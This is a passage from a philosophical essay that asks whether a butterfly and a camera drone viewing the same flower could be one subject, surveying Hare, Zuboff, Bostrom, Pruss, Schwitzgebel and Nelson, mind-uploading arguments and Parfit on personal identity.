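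Some philosophers doubt that indexicals raise a special problem. Someone can believe that Clark Kent is in the room without believing that Superman is, and perhaps Perry's failure to recognise himself was another example of the same problem. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant. But neither side has to say that believers with matching thoughts are a single believer.

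### Why this subject?

Everything so far fits the ordinary view that there are many subjects, each with its own perspective. Benj Hellie thinks this view leaves something out. *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (Conitzer, 2020) describes what Hellie called the "vertiginous question": of all these subjects, why is this one, Benj Hellie, the one whose experiences are "live"? Readers are meant to ask the same question about themselves.

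A natural response is that the question has a trivial answer. Hellie's experiences are live from Hellie's perspective, and everyone else's are live from theirs. If the butterfly and the drone are subjects, each has a view of the flower that is live from its own perspective. Asking why would be like asking why the place where someone is standing is always "here" to them.

Hellie replied with a parable that contrasts two descriptions. One is like a map of a whole constellation, showing every subject and what each is experiencing. The other is from inside a single subject. The trivial answer fits the map, but Hellie thinks the description from inside is truer to consciousness. The map could be complete and still not show which subject is me.

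A map doesn't show its reader where she is on it. Similarly, Lewis's two gods have complete knowledge of their world, but neither knows which god he is. This doesn't mean that the world contains an extra fact. The map may be complete as a map, and what the reader lacks may be a belief about where she is on it.

Caspar Hare offered a case in which the missing knowledge matters a lot. You wake after a train crash and learn that you are one of two victims, A and B. A is about to have extremely painful surgery. You know everything relevant about both of them, but you can't remember your name. You will naturally hope to be B. Hare thought the best explanation of this hope is that there are two really different ways things might be, one in which A's experiences are present and one in which B's are.

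On the ordinary view, the things I am aware of are present to me. Hare (2009), in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, drops the "to me" and argues that they are simply present. Markosian, in *Are You Special?*, explains the difference as one between a relation and a property. Being present to someone is a relation that everyone's experiences bear to the person who has them. Presence in Hare's sense is a property that an experience has or lacks on its own, as a surface is wet or dry, and only one subject's experiences have it. Hare does not deny that other people are conscious, but when they say that their pains are present, he regards the statement as "false, but rightly so" (quoted in MIT News).

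The crash gives this view only limited support. Lewis can say that you hope to have the property of being B, which is an ordinary hope about yourself and doesn't require any experience to be special. Hare also wanted to reconcile our preference for avoiding our own pain with our preference for less pain overall. If your pain is present and other people's is not, your pain might really be worse. Markosian replies that people have conflicting preferences all the time, and that this conflict is a poor reason to adopt a strange theory of reality.

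Conitzer gives a more direct argument by analogy with time. Many philosophers think the present moment is special, and not just relative to itself. He argues that they should say the same about one subject. His trip through airport security yesterday is not present as he writes, but neither is his friend David's breakfast in Australia, even though David is eating it right now. If "present" means more than "present at this time", it seems to pick out a person as well as a moment. The argument should worry anyone who thinks the present moment is special in this way, but not those who think "now" works like "here".

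### When presence moves

Hare's view has an odd consequence for machines. In another of his cases, a surgeon replaces Adam's brain with a crude silicon one that can support minimal perception. Meanwhile, an exact duplicate of Adam appears in the next room. Before the operation, Adam can imagine next having the experiences of either the silicon-brained patient or the duplicate. But Hare was convinced the silicon-brained patient would not be Adam, because he thought psychological connections make somebody the same person over time.

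He reconciled these ideas by saying that presence could move to the silicon-brained patient even though that patient was somebody else. "The one with present experiences" is then like "the world champion", a title that different people can hold at different times. Markosian thinks Adam's situation needs no such explanation, because Adam can be unsure what will happen to him and give some credence to each outcome even if one is impossible.

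If Hare is right, presence could also move from the butterfly to the drone. The butterfly's view of the flower would be present, and a moment later the drone's would be. Conitzer compares liveness to wearing a headset connected to a simulated world. One part of the program determines what happens in that world, and another determines which character's view appears in the headset. He lists several possibilities, including that the live perspective stays with one individual for life, moves to another when the first dies, or jumps back and forth between them.

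This comes closer than anything else here to one subject with both experiences. But the headset makes it seem easy because its wearer was already a subject before the program started. Without that wearer, there is only a butterfly, a drone and the property of presence, which the butterfly has first and the drone has later. The butterfly has not become the drone, just as a champion who loses the title does not become the challenger. Presence could move just as well between a butterfly and a bat, so even if it did move, the butterfly's and drone's similar views of the flower would not be the reason.

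Markosian's more basic objection is that Hare does not explain why presence should belong to only one subject, or to this one rather than another. The evidence seems to show that each of us is one conscious organism among many, including salamanders and seals. McDaniel (2012), in *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, adds that each subject's experiences might have their own variety of presence. Hare has no independent argument against this. If it were true, every subject would be special in its own way, which is close to the ordinary view.

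### Facts that belong to one subject

One can believe in first-personal facts without believing that only one subject has them. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (DeBrota and List, 2026) works out what one would have to give up to hold this view. A first-personal fact is one that holds from a subject's point of view, such as the fact that I am seeing a beige screen. It is supposed to differ from the fact that Christian List is seeing a beige screen, which is equally true from everyone else's point of view.

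Their argument can be put in terms of the butterfly and the drone:

1. For each subject, reality includes some first-personal facts.
2. There is more than one subject. Suppose that the butterfly and the drone are both subjects.
3. Facts hold absolutely. From the butterfly's position, the fact is "I am a butterfly", full stop. "Relative to the butterfly, I am a butterfly" would not do, because that is true from the drone's position too.
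4. From the drone's position, the fact is "I am not a butterfly", full stop.
5. Reality is one coherent world, so it cannot contain both facts.

At least one step must be rejected, and most philosophers and scientists would reject the first. On their view, "I am a butterfly" only expresses the impersonal fact that this particular insect is a butterfly, as "it's raining here" may express the fact that it is raining in Kyoto. Fine (2005), in *Tense and reality*, asked whether reality itself is first-personal or we only describe an impersonal reality from a first-personal point of view. Someone who rejects the second step can keep first-personal facts by holding that there is only one subject, herself. DeBrota and List classify Hare's view as solipsism of this sort, although Hare accepts that other people are conscious. They quote Fine's judgement that it is "metaphysically preposterous" for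 one person's standpoint to be privileged over everyone else's.

That leaves three ways to keep both first-personal facts and several subjects. First-personal facts might hold only relative to a subject. DeBrota and List object that a list of such facts would include "relative to the butterfly, I am a butterfly" and "relative to the drone, I am a drone" and still leave open which one I am. Or reality might be a single world that is incoherent overall but made up of coherent fragments. Or there might be many subjective worlds, one for each subject. They admit that all three options have drawbacks. They argue for taking these options seriously partly because quantum mechanics, on some assumptions, creates a similar conflict, so consciousness would not be the only reason to give up the usual picture.

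Lewis's account of belief makes the orthodox reply fairly strong. It explains what the gods and the crash victim don't know without adding any facts to the world. It leaves self-ascription unexplained, but self-ascription is at least something that thinkers do. Those who find Hellie's question compelling will object that this reply addresses what somebody believes rather than what is the case. They may be right that the question has no answer in impersonal terms, but that is not much evidence for a new kind of fact.

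First-personal facts do not help to turn two subjects into one, because the argument has to assume at least two subjects. If facts are relative, one set is relative to the butterfly and another to the drone. If reality is fragmented, each has its own fragment, and if there are many subjective worlds, each has its own world.

An exact match in experience would not remove the conflict either. Suppose the drone perfectly duplicated the butterfly's nervous system and the flower looked the same to both. "I see blue ahead" would then be true from both positions, but "I am the butterfly" would be true from only one. Someone who rejects first-personal facts can't appeal to that difference, but she can still count two experiences because they occur in two places, as she would count two copies of a book. To conclude from exact likeness that there is only one subject, she would need a separate argument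 that subjects shouldn't be counted this way, which Zuboff (1990) tries to provide in *One Self*.

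## Whether there are two subjects or one

If both visitors are subjects, almost anybody would count two of them at a moment when the butterfly is feeding and the drone is hovering beside it. They have separate bodies, so a bird could eat the butterfly and leave the drone unharmed. Their experiences have separate causes, since mud on the drone's lens would spoil its view but not the butterfly's. Their streams of experience are also separate. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) illustrates this with a concert where you experience the music, the taste of your beer and the sight of the band together. Your friend has a similar group of experiences, but nobody experiences the taste of your beer together with your friend's experience of the music. If each such group belongs to its own subject, there are two subjects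 at the flower.

One body may, however, contain two streams of experience. In the 1960s, researchers tested epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the bridge of nerves between the two halves of the brain to control their seizures. Zuboff quotes Gazzaniga and LeDoux's description of a test in which the word "spoon" flashed on the left side of a patient's view, so that only the right half of his brain received it. The patient said he had seen nothing, but his left hand could still pick out a spoon from a set of hidden objects. Zuboff thinks such cases undermine the ordinary way of counting subjects.

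### One subject everywhere

Daniel Kolak coined the term "open individualism" for the view that all conscious beings are a single subject, and defended it in *I Am You* (2004). He contrasted it with closed individualism, on which each person has a separate identity that lasts through life, and empty individualism, on which no subject lasts. Kolak compared people to the Atlantic and Pacific, which are separated on maps although water flows between them. He thought one subject could similarly live through many organisms that share no memories and know nothing of each other's experiences.

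The comparison with the oceans is less helpful than it looks, because water connects them and nothing similar connects the butterfly to the drone. Garrett Thomson objected in 2008 that even if Kolak had shown that the usual boundaries between subjects fail, it would not follow that there is exactly one subject, because subjects might not be countable.

Zuboff calls his own version universalism. In *An Introduction to Universalism*, he imagines a button that temporarily anaesthetises the bridge between the halves of your brain. You have some dull tapes to study on the evening of a concert you want to hear, so you press the button and send the concert to the right half and the tapes to the left. If a stroke had disabled the left half, you would have enjoyed the concert, and if it had disabled the right, you would have sat through the tapes. Zuboff concludes that, with both halves working, you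 do both, although each experience seems to be the whole of your evening.

Zuboff thinks an experience can be yours even though you are cut off from it. In his view, an experience is yours because of its immediacy, the first-person way in which it occurs. Your present experience would still be yours if the colours in it were different, or if years of eating other food had given you different atoms. But every experience has this immediacy for whoever has it, so he concludes that every experience is yours. Someone who had seen only one red object might think that nothing else could be red, and Zuboff thinks people make the same mistake about being "me". He accepts that there are many separate organisms and does not expect any thoughts to pass between them.

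The concert example supports only part of this. Both halves of the brain belonged to one person before she pressed the button, which is a good reason to think both experiences are hers. The butterfly and the drone were never a single system, so the case for treating them as one subject depends entirely on the claim about immediacy.

The philosopher David Pearce objects that sentient beings are numerically different. Two flowers can be the same blue and still be two flowers, so two experiences could both be immediate and still belong to different subjects. Zuboff would answer that "me" works like "blue", which can apply to many things, and not like "this flower", which picks out one. But a subject is whatever has an experience, and the butterfly and the drone each have their own. Immediacy can explain why each experience would seem to be "mine", but it doesn't make the butterfly and the drone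 the same subject.

### The odds of being born

Zuboff also has an argument from probability, which he considers decisive. He assumes that about 200 million sperm cells compete at each conception. On the ordinary view, you would never have existed if a different one had fertilized the egg. The same is true of each of your parents, so the chance of all three conceptions involving the right sperm was about 1 in 200 million cubed, or 1 in 8 septillion. Including earlier generations makes the chance far smaller. On universalism, it didn't matter which sperm fertilized the egg, because any conscious being would have been you.

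Zuboff compares these views to two games in an enormous hotel, where countless drugged people sleep in separate rooms. In the hard game, the organisers toss a coin many times for each sleeper and wake only those whose tosses match a pattern chosen beforehand. With 83 tosses (Zuboff says 75, which is too few), a sleeper's chance of waking is about the same as the chance for the three conceptions. In the easy game, they wake everyone. If you woke up and knew only that they had played one of these games, you should be almost certain it was the easy one.

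Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × P(I exist, if universalism is true) ÷ P(I exist, if the ordinary view is true)

With Zuboff's figures, the evidence multiplies the odds of universalism against the ordinary view by 8 septillion. Someone who started out thinking universalism a billion times less likely would end up thinking it 8 million billion times more likely. The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on whether those two probabilities are right.

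Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* raises the obvious objection that somebody was going to be born, and whoever it was could have reasoned in the same way. Only people who exist can wonder at their luck. It also prints Zuboff's reply. He agrees that on the ordinary view someone very lucky would have existed, but says that it would almost certainly have been someone else. Only a sleeper who wakes can work out which game the organisers played, and that doesn't make her reasoning any worse. He accepts that an outsider can't draw the same conclusion. If the organisers would show a visitor a waking player in either game, the visitor learns nothing from seeing one.

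Commenters on *A brief proof that you are every conscious thing*, an online post of Zuboff's shorter version, took the objection further. One said that the argument was like calling every card game rigged because any particular order of the cards is unlikely. A defender of Zuboff replied that an order is surprising only if it matches something independent, as when two shuffled packs agree. That is right, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with the hotel. The sleepers are in their rooms before anyone tosses a coin, so each of them can win or lose, but nobody exists before a conception to win or lose. On the ordinary view, you could only have come from certain cells, which does not imply that you were already a candidate before they met.

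Another commenter considered an existing man called Joe. The odds in the race between sperm cells are the same whichever theory of identity is true, so Joe's birth favours neither theory. The defender answered that the evidence should be "I exist", not "Joe exists". But Joe knows both, and universalism doesn't make his birth any more likely. Zuboff's calculation works only if Joe thinks of himself as a random pick from all possible people, including those never born. One commenter identified this as the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, and someone who rejects it has no reason to accept Zuboff's figures.

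Even if the argument succeeded, the identity would not depend on the flower. The butterfly would be the same subject as the drone, provided the drone had any experience, but also the same subject as every bat and every human being.

### The same state twice

A more modest proposal is that two systems share an experience only if their states match exactly. Suppose engineers have built the drone that copies a swallowtail's nervous system, and the drone and the swallowtail are now in exactly the same experiential state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the same situation with two identical brains. He called the view that there are two experiences Duplication, and the view that there is only one Unification. He added that neither view settles how many people there are, because one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

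Zuboff argued for Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A scientist feeds both the same signals, so that each supports the experience of reading the same page. He then instantly swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other. It would be odd to say that this moved you, or a quarter of you, to the other end of the table. The same is true as he swaps each of the remaining quarters. But after the last swap, all the matter has changed ends, just as if he had picked up the brains and exchanged them, and in that case you would have said that you had moved. Zuboff concluded that there was only ever one experience, and that it occurred at both ends.

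Zuboff compared an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has one novel and one Huck, and that remains true if half the pages are swapped between the copies. In the terms used earlier, he treats experiences as types and brains as tokens.

Bostrom replied that the swaps cause no difficulty for Duplication. At every stage there is a working brain at each end of the table, and each brain has an experience. We may be unsure whether to say the brains changed places or stayed put and exchanged their matter, but there are two experiences either way. This seems right. The story's puzzle about who ends up where is about identity over time, and someone can be puzzled by it without doubting that there are two experiences at each moment.

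Bostrom also gave reasons to prefer Duplication. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so the pain gives us no reason not to copy it. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nothing anyone did could then add to the pain or pleasure in the world. Bostrom thought we should reject a view with this result.

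His other main argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 degrees by chance. If the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1, which is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence for that temperature. But under Unification, each exact kind of experience exists only once, however many observers have it. There would then be as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, whatever the true temperature was, so the reading would not be evidence for any temperature.

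One objection to the argument about pain is that an unwelcome moral result doesn't make a theory false. Bostrom answered that such consequences may be part of what it means to say that there are two experiences rather than one. The argument about evidence is stronger, because anyone who uses measurements to support a theory of the universe has to explain why those measurements are good evidence. It is also hard to believe that a needle could fail to hurt you because a brain in a distant galaxy has already been in the same state as yours.

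Unification would make no difference for the ordinary drone. If the flower looks even slightly different through a camera than through a compound eye, the experiences are of different types and count as two on both views.

### Fractions of an experience

Duplication raises the question of exactly when a second experience begins. Bostrom assumed that a computer with the right program could have experiences, and imagined splitting such a computer in two. In his example, someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the length of each copper wire, so that half the current runs on each side, divides every other part in the same way, and then pulls the halves apart. Bostrom thought that the number of experiences changed when the insulation went in, because a change in one half would then no longer affect the other, and that moving the halves apart made no further difference.

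If the engineers insulate one region of the machine at a time, they might first duplicate only part of the experience, such as the sight of the flower without its smell. Bostrom found this fairly unproblematic. He was more puzzled by machines with unreliable parts. If each part of a computer does the right thing with a probability of 99%, all of them could still do the right thing throughout a run by luck. (With only a thousand independent operations, this would happen about once in 23,000 runs.) It is unclear whether such a machine carried out the program or only seemed to. A perfectly reliable machine carries it out, and a machine whose parts act at random does not, even if every part happens to do the right thing. Reliability varies smoothly between these extremes, and it would be strange for an entire experience to vanish at one exact level.

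Bostrom therefore suggested that the quantity of experience could vary by degrees. A machine might produce 0.85 of a mind, or a partly divided machine might produce 1.78 experiences of the same kind. The experience would have the same character, so nothing would look fainter or hurt less. Only the amount would differ, in the sense that two identical pains are more pain than one.

It is hard to know what 0.85 of a pain would be if it hurt exactly as much as a whole one. Bostrom acknowledged an alternative, that there is no definite answer to whether the unreliable machine carries out the program. He thought fractions could then describe the unclear cases more precisely. This alternative seems easier to accept, since the smooth range of machines shows that there is no sharp line but does not supply a number.

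### A computer made of water

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, use the splitting of a computer to argue against the idea that the right computation is enough for experience. Their computer runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1, and an empty pipe stands for 0. One kind of gate has two pipes pointing towards each other above a cup. If both are running, the jets collide and the water falls into the cup, which feeds the output pipe. A single jet shoots past the cup and down a drain, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Swapping the drain and the output gives a gate whose output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Combinations of these two gates can carry out any computation, given enough pipes and time.

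Each pipe and gate has the same shape throughout its depth, so a thin sheet can slide in along the direction of flow and divide every stream in two, leaving a complete computer on each side. If someone adds food colouring on one side, the water on the other side stays clear. Pressing a button inserts or removes the sheet.

Suppose the water computer runs a program that makes it conscious. If each run of the program has its own experience, pressing the button turns one conscious being into two, and pressing it again turns them back into one. Dividing each half gives four, and ten rounds of division in all would give 1,024, with no extra water. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". They think many people will find it hard to believe that a rich experience could arise so easily, or that the amount of experience could depend so little on the amount of matter.

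Saying that two identical computations share one experience avoids this result only while they stay identical, since a tiny change on one side of the sheet raises the same problem. If any difference is enough for a second experience, a drop of water in the wrong pipe can create a conscious being. If a certain amount of difference is needed, the last drop required to reach it can do the same. If the second experience arrives gradually, there are fractions of experience again. The view also has an ugly moral consequence. If Alice, Bob and Carol are all suffering in slightly different ways, someone could reduce the number of sufferers from three to one by making their states match, even if this meant making one of them suffer more.

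The multiplication may be less absurd than it sounds. After the sheet goes in, there are two computers, which could go on to do different things. Tearing a piece of paper in two makes two pieces without adding any paper, which isn't mysterious. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on organisation and not on mass can say the same about minds, though she must then accept that pressing a button could double the amount of suffering in a room.

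Gómez-Emilsson and Percy prefer theories that identify consciousness with a physical field, such as the electrical field in a brain. Each half of a divided field would have less energy than the whole, so slicing might divide the original consciousness without adding to it. On such a theory, the material could affect how many subjects there are, as well as whether there are any. A copper wire sliced lengthwise still works as two thinner wires, but a neuron sliced the same way would die.

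### A third mind

Functionalists may have trouble counting minds even when nobody slices anything. On their view, any system with the same organisation as a mind is also a mind, whatever is inside its components, or "boxes". Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that this gives the wrong total:

1. Take a conscious mind, A, and an exact duplicate, B, which is too far away to affect it.
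2. Treat each box in A and the matching box in B as one large box. The large box is in a given state when both of its halves are in that state, and it is broken if they ever disagree.
3. A and B always agree, so the large boxes go through the same series of states as the small ones.
4. The large boxes therefore form a third system, C, with the same organisation and history as A. If A is a conscious mind, so is C.

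There should be two minds, but functionalism implies that there are three. One could say that A and B are not minds in their own right because they are parts of C, but then C would be the only mind.

A critic will probably say that C is not a real system, since its halves have nothing to do with each other. Pruss responds by connecting them. He imagines a crowd of people who each watch one pair of boxes and will blow up C if that pair disagrees. But the boxes never disagree, so the watchers never intervene, and it is hard to believe that their watching creates a mind, or that the mind might disappear if one of them fell asleep.

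Functionalists need a rule about which collections of parts count as a system. Putnam's account of pain included one, which excluded any organism whose parts each have the right organisation for pain. This rule would exclude C. Pruss argues against such rules with the example of a tiny conscious creature that replaces one small part of your brain and does that part's job perfectly. You would presumably still have a mind, even though your brain now contained another. This is a problem for Putnam's rule, but a narrower rule could exclude systems made by pairing two complete minds without excluding a person with such a creature in their brain.

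Pruss also admits that his argument covers only minds that work without chance. Suppose a box gives one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Two such independent boxes both give the usual response 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. The large box therefore follows different rules from the small ones, and C is not a copy of A. Pruss thinks this is a poor reply for functionalists in general, because they would have to say that every possible conscious mind involves chance. But it may be enough in the case of the flower. If a swallowtail's neurons are noisy, a faithful copy must be noisy too, and the two would soon diverge. The problem would still arise for two identical drones with perfectly predictable software if they were conscious.

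### Joining them with a data link

Bostrom and Pruss keep their duplicates apart, or connect them only in ways that don't affect what the duplicates do. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider what happens when systems exchange a lot of information. Their example, adapted from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, has 200 robots on a planet and a computer in orbit, all in constant contact. They assume that computers can be conscious and that what matters is how the parts work together. On these assumptions, there is one mind if the robots only send pictures up to a computer that does all the thinking, and there are 200 if the robots do all their own thinking and the computer only passes on messages.

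Between these extremes, the robots and the computer share the thinking. Suppose twenty of the robots look at a field of flowers, and sixteen estimate that half are blue while four estimate 70%. The computer might combine these into an estimate of 54% and send it back, and the robots might revise their own estimates to match. A robot's plan to pick one flower might compete with the computer's plan to pick another, and the stronger plan would win regardless of its source. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if the connections are close enough, but not too close, there is no definite answer to whether this is one mind or 201.

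Their main reason is that engineers could add the connections bit by bit. The series would begin with 201 minds and end with one, and a single extra bit is unlikely to account for the whole change. The system might change suddenly at some point, as water does when it freezes, but there is no reason to expect this in every such series, or at exactly the right place.

Some philosophers think there must be a sharp line, because there either is or isn't something it is like to be a given robot. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply with a case in which 200 robots share a processor that produces 999,999 experiences, and each robot also has one slight experience of its own, such as a faint shape at the edge of its view. A switch turns off these extra experiences. If this reduces 200 minds to one, the number of minds changes enormously while the experiences barely change. If there are still 200 minds, they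 all have exactly the same experiences from the same processor, and it is unclear what makes them 200.

A similar series could start at the flower. Suppose engineers put electrodes in the butterfly's brain and connect them to the drone by radio. At first, the drone sends only an occasional signal that there is a flower to the left. This is communication between two subjects, if both are subjects. Next, the link carries estimates in both directions. The butterfly's brain places the flower 10 degrees to the left, the drone's software places it 20 degrees to the left, and both then steer by 15. This still doesn't make them one subject, since two people carrying a sofa can reach a similar compromise. But the engineers could keep adding connections until signals from the compound eye and the camera affected every part of both systems equally quickly, and it no longer mattered which side did a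 given piece of processing. There would then be a good case that one subject had two bodies. At some point in the series, it would be indefinite whether there was one subject or two.

It is hard to imagine what this would be like from the inside, but that may be a weak objection, because anyone who tries will imagine the experience of one definite subject. A more serious objection is that the argument assumes the flow of information determines where one mind ends and another begins. This conflicts with integrated information theory, on which only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. The butterfly and the drone would then become one subject at the exact point where the whole became more integrated than its parts. Anyone who finds such a sudden change implausible has a reason to doubt the theory.

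On either account, whether the butterfly and the drone could be one subject depends on the connection between them, not on how similar their views of the flower are. A radio tag that only let the drone follow the butterfly around the garden would be much too weak a connection.

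## Whether a subject could pass from the animal to the machine

Engineers might try to move the butterfly's mind into the drone instead of joining the two. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways of doing this with a human brain. Machines could gradually replace the brain's parts, or someone could scan it and load the result into a computer. A scan might destroy the butterfly's brain or leave the butterfly alive.

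Whichever method the engineers use, we can ask whether the subject that saw the flower beforehand is numerically the same as the one that sees it through the drone's camera afterwards. This assumes that the butterfly is a subject. It also assumes that chips can support experience, which the neuron-replacement argument was meant to show.

Philosophers usually ask this kind of question about people, and Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself", which a butterfly presumably can't do. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can also ask what it takes for a dog or a rock to go on existing, so one can ask the same about a butterfly.

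### Psychological continuity in a butterfly

On psychological-continuity theories, a later being is you if it inherits its mental features from you in the right way. Most philosophers writing on personal identity since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view. On the simplest version, a past being is you if you can remember an experience it had. A swallowtail probably can't recall past experiences, so on this version it would not remain the same being from one flower to the next.

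The memory version fails for people too. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but in old age she remembers only her legal career. The student would then be the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman. That is impossible, because if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*.

Sydney Shoemaker and others therefore replaced memory with a broader causal link. A later being is psychologically connected with an earlier one if its mental states are largely caused by the earlier one's. It is psychologically continuous with the earlier one if a chain of such connections joins them. The old woman is continuous with the student through the lawyer, even though she has forgotten the fine.

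These definitions do not require a concept of oneself, so they can apply to a butterfly. If a swallowtail learns in the morning that purple flowers contain nectar and heads for purple ones in the afternoon, its afternoon state depends on its morning state. A hunger that lasts from one flower to the next would also be a connection, if hunger in a butterfly is a mental state. Overlapping connections like these could join the first day of the butterfly's adult life to the last.

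But little of this distinguishes one swallowtail from another. If engineers scanned a newly emerged butterfly that had learned nothing, the drone would behave much as if they had scanned the butterfly's sister. It would continue this butterfly rather than the sister only because the data came from this butterfly's brain. On this theory, whether the butterfly survives scanning therefore depends heavily on what kind of cause is enough, and the theory's supporters disagree about that. Shoemaker thought a person could move to another body by having their brain state copied into it, which would let the butterfly pass into the drone. Peter Unger thought copying was not enough. Gradual replacement is more promising, since each chip takes over its job within a working brain.

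It is also unclear what the butterfly would be once in the drone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss imagines switching off an intelligent robot called Robby. Perhaps Robby still exists, as a vacuum cleaner does when it is off or a person does in deep sleep. But suppose someone prints Robby's memories on paper, erases the electronic copy, removes the battery, and later types the memories back in. It is hard to believe that Robby existed in the meantime. Pruss thinks there must always be an objective answer about whether a person exists, and that for robots there is only a convention, so he concludes that robots are not persons.

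The same problem arises whenever the drone lands for a new battery. If the butterfly has become the hardware, moving the program to a second drone leaves the butterfly behind. If it has become the running program, it may stop existing at every battery change. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that the number of subjects can be indefinite. On that view, Pruss's conclusion is too strong, because a subject's survival might be indefinite too.

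### The brain and the animal

Other theories require something physical to continue. If the subject goes wherever its brain goes, a scan does not move it, because the drone receives only a description of the neurons. Engineers could instead put the living brain into the drone. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, mentions "hybrots", which connect animal brains to robots in place of their usual bodies, and a plate of neurons that learned to fly a flight simulator. A butterfly's subject could perhaps move into a drone this way, but it would still depend on neurons.

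Replacing the brain with chips is harder to judge. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, gives the example of a sculptor who replaces tarnished bits of clay until none of the original remains. The sculpture plausibly survives, but it is made of clay at every stage. Whether a brain could survive becoming silicon depends on whether a brain is a kind of living tissue or anything that does a brain's job.

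*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) rejects the common assumption that gradual replacement preserves identity and destructive scanning does not. One reason to doubt the assumption is that the two procedures become hard to tell apart as the replacement speeds up. A surgeon might replace one neuron an hour, one a second, or all of them in a thousandth of a second. The fastest version closely resembles destroying the brain and putting a copy in its place. A defender of physical continuity can reply that in the slow version there is always a working brain, and nearly all of its parts were there a moment earlier. This reply is reasonable, but it gives no exact speed at which the procedure would become fatal.

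Animalists hold that each of us is an organism. Most think that an organism lasts as long as its bodily life continues, whatever happens to its psychology. So a butterfly with an artificial brain might survive if its body stayed alive, but it would no longer exist once the engineers had replaced all its living tissue. On this view, the resulting machine could be a subject, but not the same subject as the butterfly.

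The main objection to animalism comes from brain transplants. If surgeons put your brain into another person's head, the patient would answer to your name and remember your childhood, and most people think the patient would be you. This objection is weaker for butterflies, because a swallowtail with a new brain would make no claim about who it was.

Bernard Williams also showed that the intuition about people can change with how the story is told. If you learned that someone would erase your memories, give you another person's, and then torture you, you would probably still fear the pain. His point applies even more strongly to a butterfly, since feeling pain, if butterflies can, presumably requires no memory of yesterday. If an experimenter erased everything a swallowtail had learned and then injured it, we would naturally say that the same butterfly was hurt.

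Animalists also argue that if the butterfly's subject could move to the drone but the insect could not, the subject and the insect must have been two things all along. Both would then apparently have been seeing the flower. It would be odd to avoid this by denying that the insect sees anything, since it has compound eyes and a working brain.

Madden suggests a compromise. Organisms persist by maintaining themselves through many processes, which differ between species. In an adult human, so many of these processes are psychological that the animal might go with its cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, in a transplant. Psychology presumably plays a smaller part in how a butterfly maintains itself, so the butterfly might stay with its body. Madden also takes these processes to be biochemical, so the compromise doesn't support the idea that an organism could become a program.

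### When the copy runs while the butterfly lives

Now suppose that the scan is harmless. The butterfly goes on feeding, and the engineers switch on a drone that has inherited its mental states. Philosophers call this kind of case fission, because one earlier being seems to have two continuations. They cannot both be identical to the original:

1. Suppose the original butterfly is the butterfly now at the flower.
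2. Suppose the original butterfly is also the drone's subject.
3. Then the butterfly at the flower is the drone's subject.
4. But a bird could eat the butterfly and leave the drone's subject unharmed, so there are two of them.

A simple psychological-continuity theory implies both of the first two claims, so it has to be revised. Lewis and Perry proposed that there were two subjects even before the scan, and that these subjects shared their earlier stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of subjects in the garden this morning depend on what the engineers do this afternoon.

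The more common fix is a non-branching rule, under which a later being is you only if no other being at that time is also continuous with you. If copying a brain state counts as continuity, this rule has results that are very hard to believe. Switching on the drone would end the butterfly's subject, even though nothing had touched the butterfly. But if a bird had eaten the butterfly a minute earlier, the same subject would have survived in the drone.

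Physical theories more sensibly imply that the butterfly is the original subject and the drone's subject is new. Madden describes a similar case in gardening, where people usually regard the parent plant as the survivor and a cutting taken from it as a new plant.

A psychological theorist could copy this answer by saying that the subject follows the stronger candidate, here the one with both the old brain and the old mental states. But if the butterfly had died in the scan, the drone would have been the strongest candidate left, so whether the drone is the same subject would still depend on what happened to the butterfly. Madden replies to a similar objection about brain transplants that dividing an animal changes the animal itself. That reply doesn't work here, because a harmless scan removes nothing from the butterfly.

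In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a novel has many copies. The butterfly and the drone could then be instances of one mind but could still be two subjects, as two copies of a novel are two physical books.

### Parfit on what matters

Derek Parfit accepted the non-branching rule but concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons are going to transplant each half of your brain into a different body. By the rule, you will die if both halves survive and live if only one does. Yet you have no obvious reason to pay someone to destroy one half. For Parfit, what matters is that somebody in the future will be psychologically connected or continuous with you, whether or not that person is you.

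He also thought that once we know all the physical and psychological links between an earlier being and a later one, there is no deeper fact about whether they are the same. Whether the butterfly survived in the drone would then mostly be a question about how to describe what happened. The useful question would be how much of the butterfly's psychology the drone had inherited, and the answer would not depend on whether the butterfly was still alive.

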